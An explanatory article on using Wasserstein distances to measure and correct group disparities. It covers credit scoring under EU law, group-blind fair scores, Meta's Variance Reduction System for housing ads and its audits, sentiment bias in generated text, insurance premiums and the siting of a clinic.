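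A better defence, from Weerts and colleagues, is that many corrections aren't positive action. If a model has learned from prejudiced decisions, reproducing them is discrimination, and correcting for them is a way to stop discriminating. The developers of the dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether they could adjust their algorithm so that it recommended dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute answered that this would not be preferential treatment, and that Breeze was obliged to act. A lender using this defence would need evidence of bias in its data, since a difference in scores doesn't by itself show what caused it. Weerts and colleagues think it more promising to fix the source of the bias, for example by predicting a less biased outcome.

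Two other EU laws affect scoring. Data protection law limits fully automated decisions with serious consequences. In a case about the credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score can count as such a decision if it plays an important role in whether a bank lends. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, as Zehlike and colleagues describe in their later paper on FAIM. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

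### The cost of a group-blind rule

A lender that can't use group membership might delete it from the model. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, calculate the disparity that would remain. For a linear model with normally distributed features, they split the frequency-weighted squared Wasserstein-2 disparity into a direct part from the group variable, indirect parts from features that differ between groups, and an interaction between the two. Setting the group variable's coefficient to zero removes the direct part and the interaction but leaves the indirect parts.

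Deleting the group variable can even widen the total gap between groups. Suppose the other features put group A 0.3 ahead of group B on average, and the group variable raises group B by 0.1. Deleting that variable widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.3.

To reach parity without the group variable, the model has to use other features to make up for it. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, study the most accurate way to do this for two groups. Under mild conditions, the best group-blind fair score depends on a person's features $x$ through only two numbers. One is the best ordinary prediction of the outcome. The other is proportional to

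$$\frac{P(G = A \mid x)}{p_A} - \frac{P(G = B \mid x)}{p_B},$$

which shows how strongly the features point to one group or the other. The rule never sees the group, but it estimates it and treats people accordingly. Divol and Gaucher describe this as disparate treatment by an indirect route.

The estimate is wrong for some people and can harm them. Suppose the lender's original scores are group-blind, and 80% of group B, the disadvantaged group, but only 20% of group A live in one neighbourhood. Within each group, where people live is unrelated to their scores. To equalize the groups' average scores without changing the overall average, the lender can add 0.217 to every resident's score and subtract 0.117 from everyone else's. A group B resident then rises from 0.3 to 0.517, while a better-qualified group B applicant who lives elsewhere falls from 0.6 to 0.483 and now ranks below the resident.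 The average squared change in scores is 0.025, more than three times the 0.0075 needed if the lender could adjust scores by group, adding 0.15 to group B's and subtracting 0.05 from group A's.

Divol and Gaucher prove that if the original predictions violate parity and no one's features reveal their group with certainty, every group-blind rule that achieves parity must reverse the original order of some people within the same group or tie them.

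To see why, suppose a blind rule achieved parity and kept everyone's order. An applicant at the median that both groups share after adjustment would also have been at the median of their own group's original scores. People with the same features occur in both groups and have the same original score, so the two groups' original medians must have been equal. The same argument applies at every rank, so the original predictions already satisfied parity.

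Group-blind rules also have no formula as simple as rank matching, and one set of scores may no longer work best at every threshold. When a lender becomes stricter, the most accurate blind rule with equal approval rates across groups may approve someone it would have refused under a more lenient policy, even though it approves fewer people overall. Divol and Gaucher show that when this happens, applying a threshold to the best fair scores gives less accurate decisions than the best fair rule for at least one threshold.

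## Uses in advertising, language models, insurance and resource allocation

The applications so far, including the credit-risk method *findr*, compare the scores a lender gives to different groups. Wasserstein distances can also compare the audiences of advertisements, the tone of generated text, insurance premiums and access to public services. The reference, the weights and the people who choose them differ from case to case.

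### Meta's housing ads

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, and Meta's algorithms determine which people in that audience see the ad. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over its housing ads. It alleged that the algorithms relied partly on users' race and sex, so that the people who saw an ad differed in make-up from those eligible to see it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time, and agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System" to reduce the difference between the two audiences.

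"Variance" here does not have its usual statistical meaning. In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) explained on behalf of both parties that they would measure it with earth mover's distance. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula. Let $d_g$ be group $g$'s share of an ad's impressions (the number of times Meta showed the ad), and let $e_g$ be the group's share in the eligible audience. Then

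$$\text{variance} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_g |d_g - e_g|.$$

Meta calculates this separately for sex, with two categories, and for estimated race, with four: African American, Hispanic, white and other.

The formula follows from the definition of earth mover's distance if all categories are equally far apart, with a distance of 1 between any two. Moving an impression from one group to any other then costs the same, so only the number of moves matters. Suppose an ad has these shares:

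| | African American | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible audience | 15% | 20% | 55% | 10% |
| Ad's impressions | 25% | 22% | 45% | 8% |
| Difference | +10 | +2 | −10 | −2 |

The first two groups have a surplus of 12 percentage points, and the other two have a shortage of 12 points. The variance is 12% because at least the surplus has to move, and moving it to the groups with a shortage is enough. The surplus and the shortage are always equal because both sets of shares add up to 100%. Adding up all the absolute differences counts every move twice, so the formula divides by two. When the distances between categories are equal, the result is also the total variation distance.

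### How this differs from comparing scores

In the lender's case, each group has its own distribution of scores, and the transport plan moves scores within a group. In Meta's case, each ad has a single distribution over the groups, and the plan moves impressions from one group to another. Group frequencies here are part of the reference rather than weights on separate distances.

The two measures are still related. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves 50% of group A and 25% of group B. Group A makes up 75% of the applicants but 85.7% of those approved, so if approvals were ad impressions, the variance would be 10.7%. In general, with $r_a$ for a group's approval rate and $r$ for the overall rate,

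$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2r} \sum_a p_a \, |r_a - r|.$$

The sum is $D$ for yes-or-no decisions, with the pooled distribution as the reference. Dividing by $2r$ makes the measure relative. If the lender cut its approval rates to 5% and 2.5%, $D$ would fall from 9.4 to 0.9 percentage points, but the variance would still be 10.7%. Meta's measure therefore doesn't indicate how many people an ad reaches.

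The variance, like $D$, can also be low when a small group is excluded entirely. If a group makes up 5% of the eligible audience and never sees an ad, while the other groups see it in the right proportions relative to each other, the variance is only 5%, which meets even the stricter of the settlement's two limits.

### The eligible audience as the reference

Meta and the Justice Department agreed on the reference in their settlement. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each person is weighted by the number of ads they saw in that period.

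Heavy users therefore have more influence on the reference. If an ad's eligible audience has 50 men and 50 women, and the women saw twice as many ads as the men last month, the reference is 67% female. Showing the new ad once to each person would give a variance of 17%.

The reference also takes the advertiser's targeting as given, so if a landlord targets an area where almost everyone is white, an ad seen almost only by white people can have a variance near zero. Meta limits such targeting with separate rules, called *Special Ad Categories*. As of May 2026, US housing advertisers cannot select people by sex or ZIP code under these rules, and a target area around an address must have a radius of at least 15 miles.

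### How Meta changes who sees an ad

Whenever Meta can show someone an ad, it holds an auction among the ads that target that person. Imana and colleagues' account of the auction gives each ad a total value:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality}.$$

The estimated action rate is how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Meta usually sets the bid itself, within the advertiser's budget. Once a housing ad is running, the Variance Reduction System measures its variance at intervals and multiplies the bid for each potential viewer by a factor. A higher bid makes the ad more likely to win the auction for that viewer.

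A machine learning model decides whether to raise or lower the bid, using the latest variance and a list of numbers summarizing the viewer. The model does not receive the viewer's race or sex, but the list may still carry information about the viewer's group, as features do in the group-blind rules described earlier.

### The targets and the verified results

The settlement sets targets for coverage, which is the share of housing ads in a four-month period with a variance of at most 5% or 10%. The targets rose in three stages during 2023. The consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted, checked the results. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the table shows the first and last targets alongside figures from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* reports (2023 and 2024).

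| Variance | Target, April 2023 | Verified, January–April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Verified, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods. But in the second period, almost a third of these ads still had a race variance above 5%, and about one in seven was above 10%.

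A second, slightly lower set of targets covers all ads with at least 300 impressions. One good reason for the lower targets is that chance affects variance more when an ad has fewer impressions. If an audience is half male and half female and Meta shows an ad 300 times at random, the variance exceeds 5% about 7% of the time. With 1,000 impressions, this happens for about one ad in 700.

Race is harder to measure than sex because Meta doesn't record it. Meta estimates race from surnames and postal areas, and assigns a person to a category only if the estimated probability is above 50%. It then adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them.

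Guidehouse tested the effect of this noise on invented data. The noise raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and lowered coverage at the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%. The increase in average variance is the same upward bias that affects $W_1$ in small samples. For one ad, repeating the calculation 30 times on the same impressions gave variances from 2.9% to 26.3%.

On average, the noise should make Meta's results look worse than they are. Guidehouse later identified two exceptions. Noise can raise coverage if more ads lie just above a limit than just below it, because more ads then cross into compliance than out of it. It can also raise coverage for ads with few impressions, because Meta replaces negative counts with zero. Guidehouse concluded that neither exception affected its verification of the 2024 results.

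Guidehouse's verification consisted of recalculating variance and coverage from totals that Meta supplied for each ad. Its results matched Meta's exactly. Imana and colleagues point out that the firm had no access to Meta's internal data and ran no test ads, so it could do little to check the totals. It also received no information about costs.

### Criticisms of the settlement's measure

The measure counts impressions rather than people, so it can miss a difference in how many men and women see an ad. In an example from Imana and colleagues, a system shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman. Each sex receives half the impressions, so if the reference is also half and half, the variance is zero.

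Coverage also gives every ad the same weight, however many impressions it has. Meta could therefore meet the targets by adjusting only smaller ads. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect from a sample of almost 33,000 US political ads from 2024, assuming that housing ads vary in size in a similar way. The race target of 81% allows 19% of ads to exceed the 10% limit. If these were the largest 19%, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions. For the 5% limit, 39% of ads may exceed it, and the largest 39% accounted for 90.3% of impressions.

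This calculation shows what the settlement permits, but there is no evidence that Meta selected ads this way. Weighting ads by impressions would close the gap but would let a few huge campaigns determine the result. Imana and colleagues instead recommend separate coverage requirements for ads of different sizes.

Their third objection is that Meta can meet the targets by levelling down. Because the variance is relative, showing an ad to fewer people in the better-served group counts as an improvement even if nobody else sees it more often.

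### An independent test with real ads

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running pairs of identical ads, one labelled as a housing ad and one unlabelled. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial products. None was a real housing ad, because leaving the label off a housing ad would break Meta's rules. Each ad ran for one day with a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records and had equal numbers of black and white people and of men and women. Three repetitions gave 18 pairs for measuring race and 18 for sex.

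The race variance was above 10% in all 18 cases without the housing label, but with the label it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The sex variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 cases without the label.

These variances depend on an estimate of the reference, because only Meta knows how many ads each eligible person has seen. Imana and colleagues estimated it as the average make-up of the audiences that saw the labelled ads. This assumes that the system works, and it almost guarantees that the labelled ads look close to the reference. The stronger evidence is that ads for very different products reached similar audiences once labelled.

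The label also reduced an ad's reach by an average of 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. For the hair product, both groups saw the ad less in four of the six comparisons. The two ads in each pair ran on different audiences to avoid competing with each other, so some of the difference in any one pair may come from competition with other advertisers.

Meta extended the system to US employment and credit ads in October 2023, as its civil rights chief Austin announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). The settlement's targets don't apply to these ads. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad again under each label and compared the share of viewers who were black with the estimated reference of 42%:

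| Label | Share of viewers who were black | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60–65% | 18–23% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | 13–18% |
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2% |

The voluntary version did much less than the one with legal targets, although this comparison covers only one product.

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method, splitting the $20 equally among white men, white women, black men and black women and running a separate ad for each group. In most of 36 comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Parity therefore doesn't have to make ads more expensive than under Meta's system. Meta would have to split the budget itself, because advertisers can't target housing ads by race or sex. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, since some groups cost more to reach.

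### After court oversight

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* describes the case as the first to place Meta's ad delivery under court oversight, which was to last until June 27, 2026. Meta kept its special category for housing ads after that date. *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0* (Farah and Jain, July 29, 2026) describes new settings for housing campaigns but doesn't mention the Variance Reduction System. The category also controls which targeting options an advertiser can use, so the fact that Meta kept it doesn't show that the company still corrects who sees the ads, or that anyone outside the company still checks the results.

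### The sentiment of generated text

Language models produce text, which a second model can score. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave language models opening words that differed only in the country, occupation or first name. A classifier then rated how positive each continuation was on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives a distribution of sentiment scores for each country, occupation or name.

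Their group measure is the criterion of the earlier sections with equal weights. With $K$ values of an attribute, such as $K$ occupations, it is

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_a W_1(S_a, P),$$

where $S_a$ is the distribution of sentiment for value $a$ and $P$ pools the scores for all the values. The researchers chose both the reference and the weights. Population shares would be possible for countries, but the measure is about how a model writes, not about how many people live in each place.

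One of their examples used GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, to continue a sentence about a friend who was either a baker or an accountant. The distance between the two sentiment distributions was 0.13. If the two occupations are weighted equally, each distribution is half that distance from the pooled distribution, so the group measure would be 0.065. GPT-2 is far behind the models of 2026, and these figures are only of historical interest.

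Pooling many prompts can hide differences that cancel out. Suppose one prompt always leads to a sentiment of 0.8 for bakers and 0.4 for accountants, and another does the reverse. Both occupations then have the same overall distribution, so the group measure is zero. Huang, Zhang and colleagues therefore also used a measure with no shared reference. It compares the occupations' sentiment values separately for each prompt and averages the distances, which gives 0.4 in this example.

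Adding a penalty during training reduced the differences by making the model's internal representations more alike when only the sensitive word changed. The model still predicted text about as well as before. The evaluation also measured whether its continuations stayed relevant to the prompt, since a model can achieve a distance of zero by writing the same sentence every time.

Sampling is much less of a problem here than in an audit of people, because an auditor can generate as many texts as needed, even for the rarest group. Bias in the classifier is a bigger worry. If it scores every text that mentions a particular country 0.05 lower, the measured distance will be 0.05 even when the texts are otherwise identical. An auditor can reduce this bias by hiding the country's name before scoring the text.

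Sentiment may also be the wrong thing to measure. A model could describe two job applicants equally positively and still suggest a lower salary for one. An auditor can instead apply the same formula to the suggested salaries, which gives a distance in dollars.

### Insurance premiums

Insurers base each customer's premium on a prediction of how much that customer will cost. Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023), in *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters*, argue that removing a sensitive variable from the model is ineffective. They propose matching the groups' premiums to a Wasserstein barycenter instead of simply scaling them.

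An invented example shows the difference. An insurer's customers are 60% men and 40% women, and each sex has three equally common premiums.

| | Lowest third | Middle third | Highest third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, original | $400 | $600 | $1,100 | $700 |
| Women, original | $300 | $450 | $600 | $450 |
| Men, scaled | $343 | $514 | $943 | $600 |
| Women, scaled | $400 | $600 | $800 | $600 |
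| Both, W2 barycenter | $360 | $540 | $900 | $600 |

Scaling multiplies all the premiums in a group by the same number, so it can equalize the averages. But men's premiums remain more spread out than women's, so the $W_1$ distance between the two groups' premiums falls only from $250 to $95. Giving each person the premium at the same rank in the barycenter reduces the distance to zero.

The choice of barycenter affects the insurer's income. The W2 barycenter keeps the average premium at $600, so the insurer collects as much as before. Men are the majority, so the W1 barycenter is the distribution of men's original premiums. Raising women's premiums to match it would increase the average to $700, and the insurer would collect 17% more for the same risks.

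The weights are the groups' shares of the insurer's own customers. A competitor with the same original premiums but 80% male customers would have a different barycenter, with an average of $650. Two insurers could therefore each treat men and women equally but charge different prices to customers with the same risk. A regulator could prevent this by setting one reference for the whole market, though insurers with many high-risk customers would then need compensation.

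An insurer that adopts the method alone also risks losing customers to competitors. Suppose the original premiums match expected costs. The women in the highest third now pay $900 but cost only $600, so a rival that doesn't use the method can profitably offer them a lower price. If all the women leave, the insurer still charges an average of $600, but its remaining customers cost an average of $700. A rule for the whole market would protect insurers from this. The formula also uses the customer's sex, so the legal limits on group-aware scoring apply.

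### Allocating benefits

Deciding where to build a clinic doesn't require predictions about people, but the decision still affects groups differently. Ye and colleagues apply Wasserstein distances to such problems in their work on distributionally fair stochastic optimization. They measure what each person gains or loses from a decision. Among the decisions whose expected cost is close to the lowest achievable, they look for the one that makes the distributions of gains and losses as similar as possible across groups.

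For two groups, the problem is

$$\min_x \; W\big(U_A(x), U_B(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x) \le (1 + \varepsilon) \, C^*,$$

where $x$ is the decision, $U_a(x)$ is the distribution of benefits in group $a$, $C(x)$ is the expected cost and $C^*$ is the lowest possible cost. The planner chooses the tolerance $\varepsilon$ and decides how to measure benefits. The groups are compared directly, so there is no shared reference, and group frequencies affect only the cost.

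Suppose a town lies along a road. Group A makes up 75% of the residents and is spread equally across kilometres 0, 2, 4 and 6. Group B makes up the other 25% and is spread equally across kilometres 6, 8, 10 and 12. A planner wants to keep the residents' average distance to the clinic low.

| Clinic at kilometre | Average distance, everyone | Average, group A | Average, group B | $W_1$ between groups |
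|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.75 km | 2 km | 5 km | 3 km |
| 5.1 | 2.89 km | 2.55 km | 3.9 km | 1.35 km |
| 6 | 3 km | 3 km | 3 km | 0 |

Total travel is lowest with the clinic at kilometre 4, because most residents belong to group A. With a tolerance of 5%, the planner can move the clinic to kilometre 5.1. With 10%, the planner can move it to kilometre 6, where both groups have the same distribution of distances. Moving from kilometre 4 to kilometre 6 shortens group B's average journey by 2 km and lengthens group A's by 1 km. The tolerance also prevents extreme levelling down, since the planner can't equalize journeys by making everyone travel much further.

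Larger problems are hard to solve. For any fixed pairing of people from the two groups, the average gap between their benefits is often a convex function of the decision, so its minimum is easy to find. But $W_1$ uses the pairing with the smallest average gap, which can change with the decision, and the smallest of several convex functions may not be convex.

For example, suppose group A has two people with benefits of 0 and 1. The planner has one unit to divide between two people in group B, giving $x$ to one and $1 - x$ to the other. The distance between the groups is the smaller of $x$ and $1 - x$. It is zero at both ends and rises to 0.5 in the middle, so a search that starts near one end never reaches the other. Ye and colleagues handle such problems with mixed-integer programming, a form of optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers.

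They also give lower limits on the distance that are quicker to calculate. One is the gap between the groups' average benefits. Another, for the Wasserstein-2 distance, uses the averages $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$:

$$W_2^2 \ge (\mu_A - \mu_B)^2 + (\sigma_A - \sigma_B)^2.$$

The lower bound on the Wasserstein-2 distance is exact when both distributions are normal. With the clinic at kilometre 4, the bound is 3.11 km and the true Wasserstein-2 distance is 3.16 km. If the bound for a set of decisions is higher than the distance for a known solution, the planner can discard the whole set.

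How the planner measures benefits can matter more than the choice of statistical distance. If most of group A has cars and most of group B walks, a 3 km journey takes a few minutes for most of group A and over half an hour for most of group B. Equal distributions of kilometres would leave group B much worse off, so the planner should compare travel times instead.

Matching distributions also copies any inequality within a group. In the example with one unit to divide, splitting it equally between the two people in group B gives the worst possible result under the measure. To match group A, the planner has to give the whole unit to one of them.
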